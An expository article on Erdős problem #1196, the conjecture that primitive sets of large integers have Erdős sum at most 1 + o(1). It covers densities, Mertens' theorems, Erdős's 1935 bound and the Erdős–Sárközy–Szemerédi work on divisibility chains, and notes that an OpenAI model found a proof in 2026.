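# Erdős problem #1196 on primitive sets and its history

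## Primitive sets, Erdős's sum and the question

Erdős problem #1196 concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi raised it in the 1960s, and its number comes from erdosproblems.com, where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects Erdős's problems. They conjectured that if each member a of such a set has weight 1/(a log a), the total weight can exceed 1 by at most an amount that tends to zero as the smallest member grows. Bloom (2026) records in *Erdős Problem #1196* that OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4 Pro, prompted by Liam Price, found a proof in April 2026.

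### Primitive sets

A set of integers greater than 1 is *primitive* if no member divides another. The set {6, 10, 15} is primitive, while {6, 10, 30} is not, since 6 divides 30. The number 1 stays out because it divides everything, and because log 1 = 0 would make its weight meaningless. (All logarithms here are natural.)

The primes form a primitive set. So do the integers in the interval (x, 2x], because the smallest proper multiple of a member a is 2a, which is greater than 2x. The primes also belong to a family of primitive sets. Let Ω(n) be the number of prime factors of n, counted with repetition, so that Ω(12) = 3 because 12 = 2 · 2 · 3, and let N_k be the set of integers n with Ω(n) = k. N_1 is the set of primes, and N_2 begins 4, 6, 9, 10, 14, 15. Each N_k is primitive because if a divides b and both have exactly k prime factors, then b/a has none, so b = a. Lichtman (2023), in *A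 proof of the Erdős primitive set conjecture*, mentions a much older example, the perfect numbers 6, 28, 496 and so on, each of which equals the sum of its proper divisors.

The opposite of a primitive set is a *divisibility chain*, a sequence of integers in which each term divides the next, such as 3, 6, 12, 24. A primitive set contains at most one term of any such chain, which limits how many members it can have up to 2x, for a whole number x. Every integer up to 2x is an odd number times a power of 2, so it lies on exactly one of the chains m, 2m, 4m, 8m, ... with m odd. There are x odd numbers up to 2x, so these integers lie on x chains, and a primitive set has at most x members among them. The integers in (x, 2x] form a primitive set with exactly x members, so the bound is sharp.

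Erdős used a weighted sum instead of counting members. Counting works well up to a fixed limit but badly for infinite sets, because the share of the integers up to N that belong to a primitive set can fluctuate as N grows. It also treats 10 and 10 million alike, although 10 rules out far more multiples.

### The weight 1/(a log a)

For a set A of integers greater than 1, the *Erdős sum* is

f(A) = Σ 1/(a log a), taken over all members a of A.

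The simpler weight 1/a does not work because its sum over the primes is infinite. The divergence is very slow, since the sum of 1/p over the primes p up to x grows like log log x and first passes 3 at the prime 5,195,977. Dividing each term by log p makes the sum converge. The nth prime is roughly n log n, so its weight is roughly 1/(n log² n), and these weights have a finite sum. In an account of the subject for the University of Oxford, Lichtman describes both the divergence and the convergence as happening "just barely".

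*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the 2026 proof, introduces the weight 1/(a log a) as the derivative of log log a. Comparing a sum with an integral then shows that the total weight of the integers from 2 to x is log log x plus a constant of about 0.79, up to an error that tends to 0 as x grows. This total grows without limit, but slowly. The integers from 2 to 10^100 have a total weight of about 6.2.

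Erdős proved in 1935 that a single constant bounds f(A) for every primitive set A. A primitive set therefore omits nearly all of the available weight as the range of integers grows. The remaining questions are about the size of the constant.

The integers between x and x² weigh about log log x² − log log x = log 2, or 0.693, whether x is a thousand or 10^100. More generally, the integers between x and x^c weigh about log c, where c is the ratio of the endpoints' logarithms. A set of huge numbers is therefore not necessarily light, because a wide enough range can make up for the small size of each term.

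### What the problem says

For a number x ≥ 2, look at all primitive sets whose members are all at least x, and let M(x) be the supremum of their Erdős sums. The supremum is the smallest number that none of these sums exceeds. It differs from a maximum in that no single set has to reach it. As x increases, fewer sets qualify, so M(x) can only fall or stay where it is. Since it cannot drop below 0, it has a limit. Problem #1196 is whether

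lim M(x) ≤ 1 as x → ∞.

The usual shorthand is f(A) ≤ 1 + o(1) for primitive sets A contained in [x, ∞), where o(1) is a quantity that tends to 0 as x grows. The original version, in Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi's *On divisibility properties of sequences of integers* (1968), is that for every ε > 0 there is a k such that any primitive sequence with all its terms above k has Erdős sum less than 1 + ε. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1196*, an entry in a library of conjectures written for the proof checker Lean, has a strict inequality, f(A) < 1 + o(1). This is equivalent, because one can enlarge the o(1) term slightly.

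The o(1) must depend only on x, not on A. Otherwise the problem would be trivial. The sum over any fixed infinite primitive set converges, so the sum over its members that are at least x tends to 0 as x grows. The problem is difficult because a different set may give the largest sum for each x, so a bound has to hold for all of them at once.

The o(1) also cannot be dropped to give f(A) ≤ 1 for every x. The odd primes together with 4 form a primitive set of numbers that are all at least 3, and its Erdős sum is about 0.915 + 0.180, or 1.096. The conjecture allows such an excess for small x and requires only that it tend to 0 as x grows.

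### Two calculations

It is not obvious why the number 1 should appear at all. The familiar primitive sets give no hint of it.

Take the integers in (x, 2x] first. Their Erdős sum is close to the integral of 1/(t log t) from x to 2x, which is

log log 2x − log log x = log(1 + log 2 / log x) ≈ log 2 / log x.

This tends to 0. The interval has as many members as a primitive set can have up to 2x, but almost no weight, because log log 2x is only slightly larger than log log x.

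By the prime number theorem, about one integer in log t is prime near t. The sum of 1/(p log p) over primes p > x is therefore close to the integral of 1/(t log² t) from x to infinity, which equals 1/log x. Lichtman and Pomerance (2018), in *The Erdős conjecture for primitive sets*, state this as an asymptotic equality, meaning that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1. The sum over these primes is therefore larger than the sum over the interval by a factor of about 1/log 2 ≈ 1.44, but it also tends to 0 as x grows.

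The table gives the leading terms of these formulas for a few values of x, with the weight of all the integers up to x for comparison.

| x | All integers from 2 to x | Integers in (x, 2x] | Primes above x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 2.73 | 0.100 | 0.145 |
| 10^6 | 3.42 | 0.050 | 0.072 |
| 10^12 | 4.11 | 0.025 | 0.036 |
| 10^100 | 6.23 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

M(x) does not tend to 0, although these two examples alone might suggest that it does. Lichtman (2019) proved in *Almost primes and the Banks-Martin conjecture* that f(N_k) tends to 1 as k grows. The smallest member of N_k is 2^k, so for any x, all of N_k lies above x once k is large enough. M(x) is therefore at least 1 for every x, and a positive answer to #1196 makes the limit exactly 1.

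The log log scale shows how spread out a counterexample would have had to be. The integers between x and x^e, where e = 2.718..., have a total weight of about log e = 1, so any set within that range, primitive or not, satisfies the conjecture. A primitive set with a sum of 1.1, say, would need members well beyond x^e. It would also need to keep a substantial share of the weight across a wide stretch of the log log scale, even though each member excludes all its other multiples. For x = one million, x^e is about 2 × 10^16, so computing sums numerically could never have revealed much about the limit.

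### The largest sum of all

If small members are allowed, the answer is different. The largest Erdős sum of any primitive set is

f(N_1) = Σ 1/(p log p) = 1.6366...,

and the set of all primes reaches it. Erdős conjectured this, and Lichtman proved it. In the notation above, M(2) = 1.6366.

The first four primes contribute about three quarters of this total: 0.7213 from 2, 0.3034 from 3, 0.1243 from 5 and 0.0734 from 7. All four are excluded once x exceeds 7, which is why the primes, though they maximize the sum overall, give a small sum when restricted to large numbers. The overall maximum bounds the sum for sets of large numbers, since M(x) ≤ M(2), but the limit of M(x) could still be anywhere between 1 and 1.6366.

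The remaining quarter of the sum arrives very slowly. To get ten correct decimals by adding terms one would need 1/log x to be below 10^(−10), which means primes with more than four billion digits. The known value comes instead from an identity that turns up all over the subject:

1/(a log a) = ∫ a^(−t) dt, with t running from 1 to infinity.

To check it, note that the antiderivative of a^(−t) in t is −a^(−t)/log a, which vanishes at infinity and equals −1/(a log a) at t = 1. Summing over a set A gives

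f(A) = ∫ (Σ a^(−t)) dt, again from 1 to infinity.

We can swap the sum and the integral because every term is positive. The integrand is then a sum of pure powers, which is much easier to handle than a sum involving logarithms.

For the primes, the inner sum is P(t) = Σ p^(−t), the prime zeta function. Henri Cohen computed it from the Riemann zeta function ζ(t) = Σ n^(−t), the same sum over all positive integers. Unique factorisation into primes gives log ζ(t) = P(t) + P(2t)/2 + P(3t)/3 + ..., which can be inverted to write P(t) as a combination of log ζ(t), log ζ(2t), log ζ(3t) and so on. These terms shrink fast because ζ(s) quickly approaches 1 as s grows. Integrating the result gives f(N_1) to high precision, and Lichtman prints fifty digits.

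### Densities and Mertens' theorems

The older proofs about primitive sets treat the Erdős sum indirectly, by comparing it with a density, which measures the fraction of all integers that a set contains.

The *natural density* of a set S of positive integers is the limit, as x grows, of the fraction of integers up to x that belong to S. The even numbers have natural density 1/2. Some sets have no natural density. For example, the integers whose first decimal digit is 1 make up about five ninths of the integers up to 2 × 10^n but only about one ninth of those up to 10^n, so the fraction has no limit. Such sets still have an *upper* and a *lower* density, the largest and smallest values that the fraction keeps returning to or approaching. Every primitive set has lower density 0, but Pomerance (2019) points out in *Erdős and primitive sets* that the upper density can be positive.

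The *logarithmic density* smooths out swings of this kind. It is the limit of

(1/log x) · Σ 1/n, taken over the members n of S up to x.

The integers with first digit 1 have logarithmic density log 2/log 10, or about 0.301. Erdős and colleagues note that every set with a natural density also has a logarithmic density, but the converse is false. When both exist, they are equal. Using the weight 1/(n log n) instead and dividing by log log x gives the *log log density*. The weights 1, 1/n and 1/(n log n) are the derivatives of x, log x and log log x. Every primitive set has log log density 0 because f(A) is bounded for primitive sets, so the Erdős sum gives a finer measure of their size.

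Densities lead to primes through products. The multiples of a number a have density 1/a. The integers that avoid the primes 2, 3 and 5 have density (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3)(1 − 1/5) = 4/15, which one can confirm by finding 8 of them in every block of 30. In general the integers with no prime factor up to y have density equal to the product of 1 − 1/p over the primes p up to y. Franz Mertens worked out in the nineteenth century how this product and two related sums behave:

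- The sum of (log p)/p over primes p ≤ x is log x + O(1).
- The sum of 1/p over primes p ≤ x is log log x + O(1).
- The product of 1 − 1/p over primes p ≤ x is asymptotically equal to 1/(e^γ log x).

Here O(1) is an error whose size stays below some fixed bound for all x. The number γ = 0.577... is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, the limit of 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n − log n, and e^γ = 1.781.... Once one knows that the error in the second statement converges, that statement implies that the product in the third shrinks like a constant times 1/log x, because the logarithm of 1 − 1/p is −1/p minus terms of order 1/p², whose sum over all primes is finite. Finding that the constant is 1/e^γ takes more work.

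This constant links densities to the Erdős sum. An integer has least prime factor p if it is divisible by p but not by any smaller prime. The density of such integers is 1/p times the product of 1 − 1/q over the primes q < p, which gives 1/2 for p = 2, 1/6 for p = 3 and 1/15 for p = 5. By Mertens' product theorem, this density is close to 1/(e^γ p log p) when p is large, which is the weight of p in the Erdős sum divided by e^γ. As Lichtman and Pomerance note, the densities for all primes add up to 1, because every integer greater than 1 has a least prime factor, and the integers whose least prime factor exceeds y have density tending to 0 as y grows. The primes therefore have a bounded Erdős sum, since they divide the integers into disjoint classes whose densities cannot add up to more than 1.

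## The 1930s: abundant numbers and Erdős's bound of 1935

Primitive sets came out of a question about sums of divisors. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, including n itself. A number n is *perfect* if σ(n) = 2n, *abundant* if σ(n) > 2n, and *deficient* if σ(n) < 2n. For example, 12 is abundant because its divisors add up to 28, and 10 is deficient because its divisors add up to 18. Around 1930, Erich Bessel-Hagen asked in a book on number theory whether the abundant numbers have a natural density. Harold Davenport, Sarvadaman Chowla, Felix Behrend and Erdős independently found that they do, as Tenenbaum (2013) recounts in *Some of Erdős' unconventional problems in number theory, thirty-four years later*.

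### The density of the abundant numbers

Davenport's theorem of 1933 is more general. As Pollack and Pomerance (2013) state it in *Paul Erdős and the Rise of Statistical Thinking in Elementary Number Theory*, the integers with σ(n)/n ≤ u have a natural density D(u) for every real u, and D is continuous. The perfect numbers therefore have density 0, since otherwise D would jump at u = 2. The abundant numbers have density 1 − D(2), which Behrend placed between 0.241 and 0.314. Its decimal expansion begins 0.2476. Davenport's proof was analytic and relied on averages of complex powers of σ(n)/n.

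Erdős gave an elementary proof that the abundant numbers have a density in his 1934 paper *On the Density of the Abundant Numbers*. We count the perfect numbers as abundant here, which does not affect the density. The ratio σ(n)/n equals the sum of 1/d over the divisors d of n, so it is larger for every proper multiple of n. Every multiple of an abundant number is therefore abundant, and the abundant numbers are exactly the multiples of the minimal ones, 6, 20, 28, 70, 88 and so on. These minimal numbers, called the *primitive abundant numbers*, form a primitive set.

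Erdős then used the fact that if the sum of 1/a over a set converges, the multiples of its members have a natural density. We can prove this by assigning each multiple to the smallest member that divides it. The integers assigned to a given member a recur periodically, so they have a density, and they never make up more than 1/a of the integers up to any N. Because the sum of 1/a converges, the integers assigned to members beyond some point make up a negligible share of the integers up to any N. The density of the whole set of multiples is therefore the sum of the separate densities.

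It remains to show that primitive abundant numbers are rare enough. Let n be one of them, with largest prime factor p. Since n/p is deficient,

2 ≤ σ(n)/n < 2(1 + 1/p).

The largest prime factor p of an integer is usually large, so for a primitive abundant number n, σ(n)/n usually lies in a very narrow window just above 2. Erdős set aside a small number of exceptions up to N and showed that each remaining n has a prime factor q that divides it only once, with q at least (log N)^10 but smaller than √p. No two of these n have the same quotient n/q, because their values of σ(n)/n would then differ by too much for both to fit in the window. The quotients are at most N/(log N)^10, so there are at most that many such n. With the exceptions included, the number of primitive abundant numbers up to N is o(N/log² N), which is small enough for the sum of their reciprocals to converge.

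### Besicovitch's sets

The argument raised two questions. Chowla asked whether the multiples of every set of integers have a natural density, and he, Davenport and Erdős asked whether every primitive set has density 0. The familiar primitive sets all do, and Niven records in *The Asymptotic Density of Sequences* that this had been conjectured for every primitive set. In 1934 Abram Besicovitch showed in *On the density of certain sequences of integers* that the answer to both questions is no.

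His construction depends on the density D(x) of the integers that have a divisor in (x, 2x]. For x = 3 these are the multiples of 4, 5 and 6, and D(3) = 7/15. Besicovitch proved that D(x) comes arbitrarily close to 0 for suitable large x. The reciprocals of the integers in (x, 2x] add up to about log 2 ≈ 0.693, so D(x) can be small only if the sets of multiples of these integers overlap heavily.

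Erdős (1935), in *Note on Sequences of Integers No One of Which Is Divisible by Any Other*, proved that D(x) tends to 0 as x grows, by an argument that accounts for the overlap. Nearly all integers have close to log log x prime factors below x. In a product bc with c in (x, 2x], c typically has about log log x prime factors and b has about as many below x, so bc has about twice the normal number, which few integers have. D(x) decays very slowly, though. Pomerance gives its order as 1/((log x)^0.086 (log log x)^1.5).

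To build the primitive set, we fix a small ε > 0 and choose a rapidly growing sequence x₁, x₂, x₃, ... for which the densities D(x₁), D(x₂), ... sum to less than ε. We take all the integers in (x₁, 2x₁], then those in (x₂, 2x₂] that are not multiples of any integer already chosen, and continue in the same way. The result is primitive because no integer in a block (x, 2x] divides another in that block, and the construction leaves out all multiples of earlier members.

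If the sequence grows fast enough, these omissions remove at most a fraction ε of the integers in each block. The set then has at least (1 − ε)x_j members up to 2x_j, so its upper density is at least (1 − ε)/2. But just before a block begins, almost none of the integers up to that point are in the set, so its lower density is 0. Martin and Pomerance (2011), in *Primitive sets with large counting functions*, describe the count of members as occasionally large but usually extremely small. The same blocks also answer Chowla's question, since their multiples have lower density below ε but upper density at least 1/2.

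The upper density of a primitive set cannot exceed 1/2. Erdős credited the proof, which uses the chains m, 2m, 4m, ..., to M. Wachsberger and E. Weissfeld.

Besicovitch's sets can have an Erdős sum f(A) close to 0. Each block adds nearly log 2 to the sum of 1/a, which therefore diverges, but it adds at most about log 2/log x_j to f(A). These contributions to f(A) have a small total when x₁ is large and the later x_j grow fast.

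### Two proofs that the lower density is 0

In 1935, Behrend and Erdős each proved, by very different methods, that every primitive set has lower density 0. Their papers appeared in the same volume of the Journal of the London Mathematical Society.

Behrend found a constant C such that, for every primitive set A and every x ≥ 3,

Σ 1/a ≤ C log x / √(log log x), taken over the members a ≤ x.

Ahlswede and Khachatrian, in *Classical Results on Primitive and Recent Results on Cross–Primitive Sequences*, explain that Behrend reduced the problem to squarefree numbers, which are products of distinct primes. Each squarefree number corresponds to its set of prime factors, and one divides another exactly when its set is contained in the other's. Emanuel Sperner had shown in 1928 that among the subsets of a set with N elements, a family in which no subset contains another has at most as many members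 as there are subsets of size N/2 (rounded down if N is odd), which is about 0.8 · 2^N/√N. The square root in Behrend's bound comes from this estimate with N around log log x, the typical number of prime factors of an integer near x. S. Pillai showed in 1939 that Behrend's bound has the right order of growth, and Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi found the best constant in 1967.

Dividing Behrend's inequality by log x shows that every primitive set has logarithmic density 0. The lower density is never larger than the logarithmic density, so it is 0 too.

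Erdős proved instead that f(A) is at most an absolute constant. To connect this with density, let A(t) be the number of members of A up to t. Martin and Pomerance use the identity

f(A) = ∫ A(t) · (1/(t² log t) + 1/(t² log² t)) dt, with t running from 2 to infinity.

If the lower density were positive, A(t) would be at least ct for some c > 0 and all large t. The integrand would then be at least c/(t log t), whose integral grows like c log log t. Since f(A) is finite, the lower density must be zero.

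Neither theorem implies the other. Behrend's inequality alone would allow the Erdős sum of the members up to x to grow like √(log log x), whereas Erdős's theorem gives no rate at which the logarithmic density tends to 0. Problem #1196 is whether a sharper form of Erdős's bound holds when the members are large.

### Erdős's argument

Let P(a) be the largest prime factor of a. For each a > 1, define

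L_a = {ba : every prime factor of b is at least P(a)}.

The number b = 1 qualifies, so a itself belongs to L_a. For a = 4, P(a) = 2 and b can be any positive integer, so L_4 consists of all multiples of 4. For a = 6, P(a) = 3 and b must be odd, so L_6 consists of 6, 18, 30, 42 and so on.

A number n belongs to L_a exactly when a is the product of the first few prime factors of n (or of all of them), listed in increasing order with repetition. For n = 60 = 2 · 2 · 3 · 5, these products are 2, 4, 12 and 60, so 60 belongs to L_2, L_4, L_12 and L_60. It belongs to no other L_a, even for other divisors of 60 such as 6, 10 and 15.

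**The sets L_a are disjoint.** Suppose that n belongs to both L_a and L_a', where a and a' are different members of a primitive set. Then a and a' are both products of the first few prime factors of n, taken from the same ordered list. The one with fewer factors divides the other, which contradicts primitivity. For n = 60, the products form the divisibility chain 2, 4, 12, 60, which can be found by repeatedly dividing 60 by the largest prime factor. Alexeev and colleagues call this the Mertens chain and find it implicit in much of the work on primitive sets since 1935.

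**Their densities add up to at most 1.** The number b must avoid every prime below P(a), so the possible values of b have density ∏ (1 − 1/p) over those primes. Multiplying them all by a spreads them out by a factor of a. Writing d(L_a) for the density of L_a, we get

d(L_a) = (1/a) · ∏ (1 − 1/p), taken over the primes p < P(a).

The sets L_a are disjoint, so for any finite number of members a of A, the densities of the sets L_a add up to the density of their union, which is at most 1. Since this bound holds for every finite subset of A, the sum over all of A is also at most 1.

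Erdős originally required the prime factors of b to be strictly larger than P(a), which multiplies each density by 1 − 1/P(a). To prove that the densities add up to at most 1, he supposed that finitely many of them added up to more than 1. The sieve of Eratosthenes, which counts integers that avoid a given list of primes, then counts the members of each set up to N with an error that does not grow with N. For large N, the disjoint sets would together contain more than N of the integers up to N, which is impossible.

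**From densities to the Erdős sum.** For a prime q, let R(q) be the reciprocal of log q · ∏ (1 − 1/p), where the product runs over the primes p < q. By Mertens' product theorem, R(q) tends to e^γ as q grows. The definitions give the exact identity

1/(a log a) = (log P(a)/log a) · R(P(a)) · d(L_a).

Since P(a) ≤ a, the first factor is at most 1. Dropping it replaces log a with log P(a) in the weight. The second factor stays below a fixed constant because R(q) has a finite limit. Hence f(A) is at most that constant times the sum of the densities. That sum is at most 1, which proves Erdős's theorem.

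Computations by Lichtman imply that the largest value of R(q) is R(7) = 1.927..., so the modern version gives f(A) < 1.928 for every primitive set. With Erdős's original densities, the corresponding ratio is largest at q = 2, where it equals 2/log 2 = 2.885.... This agrees with the bound of 2.886 that Erdős and Zhenxiang Zhang later derived from the 1935 argument, according to Lichtman and Pomerance.

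### Sets of large numbers

Requiring all members of A to be at least x does not justify replacing R(P(a)) by its limit e^γ, because a large number can have a small largest prime factor. The powers of 2 are the extreme case, since P(2^k) = 2 for every k.

Such members turn out to contribute almost nothing. Take those with P(a) ≤ log x. For these the factor log P(a)/log a, which Erdős's argument discards, is at most log log x/log x. Their total weight is therefore at most 1.928 · log log x/log x, which tends to 0. For the other members P(a) exceeds log x, so R(P(a)) is at most e^γ + o(1), with an error that depends only on x. Adding the two parts gives

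f(A) ≤ e^γ + o(1) for primitive sets A contained in [x, ∞).

Lichtman handles the members with small P(a) in another way, which produces no error term for composite numbers. If a is composite, then a ≥ 2P(a). An explicit version of Mertens' theorem, due to J. Barkley Rosser and Lowell Schoenfeld, shows that 1/log(2q) is less than e^γ times the product of 1 − 1/p over the primes p < q. Taking q = P(a) gives

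1/(a log a) < e^γ · d(L_a) for every composite a.

If a is prime, then P(a) = a ≥ x, so Mertens' theorem applies directly.

### A worked example

Let A = {4, 6, 9, 10, 15, 25}, the set of products of two primes, possibly equal, chosen from 2, 3 and 5. Every member has exactly two prime factors, so A is primitive. All its members are composite, so the last inequality applies to each.

| a | P(a) | d(L_a) | e^γ · d(L_a) | 1/(a log a) | log P(a)/log a |
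|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.445 | 0.180 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 3 | 1/12 | 0.148 | 0.093 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 3 | 1/18 | 0.099 | 0.051 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 5 | 1/30 | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.70 |
| 15 | 5 | 1/45 | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.59 |
| 25 | 5 | 1/75 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.50 |
| Total | | 0.458 | 0.815 | 0.404 | |

For a = 10, for instance, b must avoid 2 and 3, so the density is (1/10)(1/2)(2/3) = 1/30. The union of the six sets consists of the integers whose two smallest prime factors, counted with repetition, both come from 2, 3 and 5. These make up about 46 percent of all integers. The argument gives an upper bound of 0.815 for f(A), about twice its true value of 0.404.

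Most of the discrepancy comes from the last column. Replacing log a by log P(a) doubles the weight of each of the squares 4, 9 and 25. For larger numbers the factor can be much greater; for a = 2^100 it is 100.

The loss matters for #1196 because the conjectured bound is 1 and the argument gives 1.781. If every member of A satisfies P(a) ≤ √a, then log P(a)/log a is at most 1/2, and keeping this factor gives f(A) ≤ e^γ/2 + o(1), about 0.891, which is below 1. A counterexample would therefore have needed substantial weight on members with P(a) > √a. Primes are the extreme case, with P(a) = a and no loss, but the primes above x have total weight only about 1/log x. The difficult members are composite numbers such as 6p, where p is a prime much larger than 6.

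Disjointness alone cannot rule out a large sum from such numbers. The proof that the sets L_a are disjoint uses only that no member of A lies in L_a for another member a. The set {3, 6} meets this weaker condition because 6 is not in L_3, but it is not primitive because 3 divides 6. Lichtman calls sets that meet the weaker condition L-primitive and showed that e^γ is essentially the best possible bound for them. Any improvement for primitive sets therefore has to use more of the divisibility condition than Erdős did.

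## The 1960s: Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi pose the question

Behrend and Erdős had shown in 1935 that a set of integers with positive lower density cannot be primitive, so at least one member divides another. Thirty years later Erdős returned to the subject with Sárközy and Szemerédi. They asked how many pairs a, b with a dividing b a large set must contain, and how long a divisibility chain it must contain. The three wrote ten papers together on these questions, beginning in 1966, and problem #1196 came out of their work on chains.

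### Counting pairs

Let T(x) be the number of pairs of members a, b of a set A with a dividing b and b ≤ x. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi (1966), in *On the divisibility properties of sequences of integers*, proved that if A has positive upper logarithmic density, then

T(x) > x · exp(c · √(log log x) · log log log x)

for some c > 0 and infinitely many x. They also found a set of positive density for which T(x) stays below an expression of the same form, with a larger c, for every x.

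Like Behrend, they treated a squarefree number as a set of primes. By averaging over the integers up to N, they found a squarefree number m with n ≥ log log N prime factors such that a fixed share of its 2^n divisors belong to A, apart from a common square factor that they had already divided out. They then proved that in any family of at least c · 2^n subsets of a set with n elements, some subset contains at least exp(c'√n · log n) of the others. This is the right order of magnitude. Nearly all subsets have sizes within a few multiples of √n of n/2, so going from one of these to another inside it removes at most a few multiples of √n elements, and there are about exp(c''√n · log n) ways to do that.

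### The sharp constant in Behrend's bound

The same concentration around a middle size determines how large the sum of 1/a can be. Erdős, Sárközi and Szemerédi (1967), in *On an extremal problem concerning primitive sequences* (the early papers often spell Sárközy's name with a final i), proved that the maximum over all primitive sets of integers up to x is

max Σ 1/a = (1 + o(1)) · log x / √(2π log log x).

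Behrend and Pillai had already found the order of magnitude, so the new part was the constant 1/√(2π). Erdős had stated the formula in 1948 but only indicated a proof of the upper bound. Ian Anderson later showed that this argument gives a bound too large by a factor of √2.

The formula comes from estimating the sum of 1/a over the integers a up to x with exactly k prime factors. By Mertens' theorem, the sum of 1/p over the primes up to x is about log log x. In the kth power of that sum, the reciprocal of each product of k distinct primes appears k! times, so for k near log log x the sum of 1/a is roughly (log log x)^k/k!. Adding these estimates over all k gives e^(log log x) = log x, which is about the sum of 1/n over all integers up to x. The largest term has k near log log x, and by Stirling's formula it is about log x/√(2π log log x). For x = 10^100 that is about 39, or 17 percent of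 the total of 231.

Let K be log log x rounded down. The members of N_K up to x form a primitive set, so the maximum is at least as large as the formula. It is harder to show that no primitive set does better. The authors did this by taking any primitive set and moving it into N_K. They replaced each member with more than K prime factors by its divisors in N_K, and each member with fewer than K by some of its multiples in N_K. The new divisors, the new multiples and the members already in N_K do not overlap. For instance, if a number were both a divisor of a and a multiple of a', then a' would divide a, which is impossible in a primitive set.

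It remains to check that the sum of reciprocals hardly shrinks. Let U be a set of integers up to x with r > K prime factors each, and let V be the set of their divisors with r − 1 prime factors. If we multiply every v in V by every prime p ≤ x, each u in U turns up once for each distinct prime that divides it. That is at least r − 100 log K times, apart from integers with many repeated prime factors, whose reciprocals have a negligible sum. Hence

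(r − 100 log K) · Σ 1/u ≤ (Σ 1/p) · Σ 1/v,

where Σ 1/p is at most K plus a constant. While r is above K + 200 log K, moving down one level does not reduce the sum at all. In each of the last 200 log K steps the sum keeps at least a fraction 1 − 200 log K/K of its value, and the product of these fractions tends to 1 as K grows.

Moving up is similar, except that the products might exceed x. The proof therefore uses only primes up to x^(1/K²) as multipliers, so after at most K steps every number is still below x^(1+1/K). The reciprocals of the integers between x and x^(1+1/K) sum to about (log x)/K, which is negligible next to (log x)/√K.

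The best set changes with x, because K does. In their survey at a 1968 colloquium in Debrecen, Erdős and colleagues reported that for any single infinite primitive set, the sum of 1/a up to x is o(log x/√(log log x)), which is of smaller order than the sum for the best set at each x. An infinite primitive set can still be fairly dense at every scale. In *On the Counting Function of Primitive Sets of Integers*, Ahlswede, Khachatrian and Sárközy (1999) constructed, for every ε > 0, one with more than x/(log log x · (log log log x)^(1+ε)) members up to every large x. This would be impossible with ε = 0, because the Erdős sum would diverge.

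The 1967 theorem does not settle #1196 because, like Behrend's inequality, it allows the Erdős sum of the members up to x to grow like √(log log x).

### Infinite divisibility chains

Davenport and Erdős proved in 1937 that every set A of positive upper logarithmic density contains an infinite divisibility chain. They began with the set of all multiples of members of A. Besicovitch had shown that this set may have no natural density, but they proved that it always has a logarithmic density. That density is the limit, as k grows, of the density of the multiples of the first k members a₁, ..., a_k.

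Suppose that A has upper logarithmic density δ > 0. For large enough k, the integers that are multiples of some member of A but of none of a₁, ..., a_k have logarithmic density less than δ. The members of A that are multiples of at least one of a₁, ..., a_k must then have positive upper logarithmic density. So for at least one of a₁, ..., a_k, say a, the multiples of a in A also have positive upper logarithmic density. We take a as the first term of the chain, then repeat the argument with the members of A that are proper multiples of a to get the next term, and continue indefinitely.

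The argument does not show how fast the terms grow. In their 1966 paper on chains, Erdős and colleagues showed that the chain can be chosen to have, for some c > 0 and infinitely many y, at least c√(log log y) terms up to y. A variant of their example shows that this is the right order. For each m in a rapidly growing sequence, the set contains the integers n in the block (√m, m] whose number of prime factors, Ω(n), is within √(log log m) of log log m. These integers make up a fixed share of each block, so the set has positive upper logarithmic density. But Ω(n) increases by at least 1 from each term of a chain to the next, so a chain has at most about 2√(log log m) terms in a block, and the earlier blocks add few.

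This example has log log density 0, because each block adds at most about log 2 to the Erdős sum. Chains can be much longer when the log log density is positive, a case that the authors found more interesting. Let Δ be the *upper log log density* of A, which is the limit superior of the Erdős sum of the members up to x divided by log log x. If Δ > 0, then A contains an infinite chain for which

lim sup (number of terms up to y)/log log y ≥ Δ/e^γ.

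Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi proved this in detail with a smaller constant and remarked that one can easily get as close to Δ/e^γ as one likes. Lichtman states the theorem in the form above. The three also conjectured that Δ/e^γ can be replaced by Δ, which is now problem #1217 on Bloom's site.

No constant larger than Δ is possible. Almost all integers n have close to log log n prime factors, so the set of these typical integers has log log density 1. Since Ω increases along a chain, a chain of typical integers has at most about log log y terms up to y.

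It is also impossible to guarantee a bound for every large y instead of infinitely many. Suppose that for each m we choose an interval far out whose upper end is enormous compared with its lower end, and remove all multiples of m in that interval from the integers. If the intervals are disjoint and in order of m, the remaining set has density 1, because only about 1/m of the mth interval is removed. But a chain that contains m has no terms in the mth interval, so it has very few terms up to the interval's upper end y compared with log log y.

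### Peeling a set into primitive layers

The constant e^γ appears in both the chain theorem and Erdős's bound for primitive sets of large numbers because a simple construction connects chains with primitive sets.

If the longest divisibility chain in a finite set A has h terms, then A can be split into at most h primitive layers. The first layer contains the members that no other member divides, the second contains the members with that property once the first layer is removed, and so on. Every member of a later layer is a multiple of some member of the layer before it, so there are at most h layers. For example, {4, 6, 8, 12, 18, 24, 36} has the layers {4, 6}, {8, 12, 18} and {24, 36}, and one of its longest chains is 4, 12, 24.

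If all members of A are at least x, each layer has an Erdős sum of at most M(x), the supremum for primitive sets of numbers from x on. Therefore

f(A) ≤ h · M(x).

Alexeev and colleagues also use the inequality in the other direction to show that a set A of numbers at least x must contain a chain of at least f(A)/M(x) terms.

Let A be an infinite set with upper log log density Δ, and fix x. For infinitely many y, the members between x and y have an Erdős sum of at least (Δ − o(1)) log log y, because the members below x contribute only a bounded amount. So A has a chain of at least (Δ/M(x) − o(1)) log log y terms between x and y. By Erdős's argument, M(x) is at most e^γ + o(1), so taking x large gives a constant arbitrarily close to Δ/e^γ. If M(x) tends to 1, as stated in #1196, the constant can be made arbitrarily close to Δ.

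### The question in the Debrecen survey

In the Debrecen survey, directly after their theorem on chains, Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that, for any ε > 0, primitive sequences of large enough numbers have Erdős sums below 1 + ε. They wrote c₁ for the upper log log density and c₂ for the constant in the chain theorem, and noted that c₂ lies between c₁/e^γ and c₁. They thought that c₂ might equal c₁, and wrote that this "would probably follow" from the conjecture.

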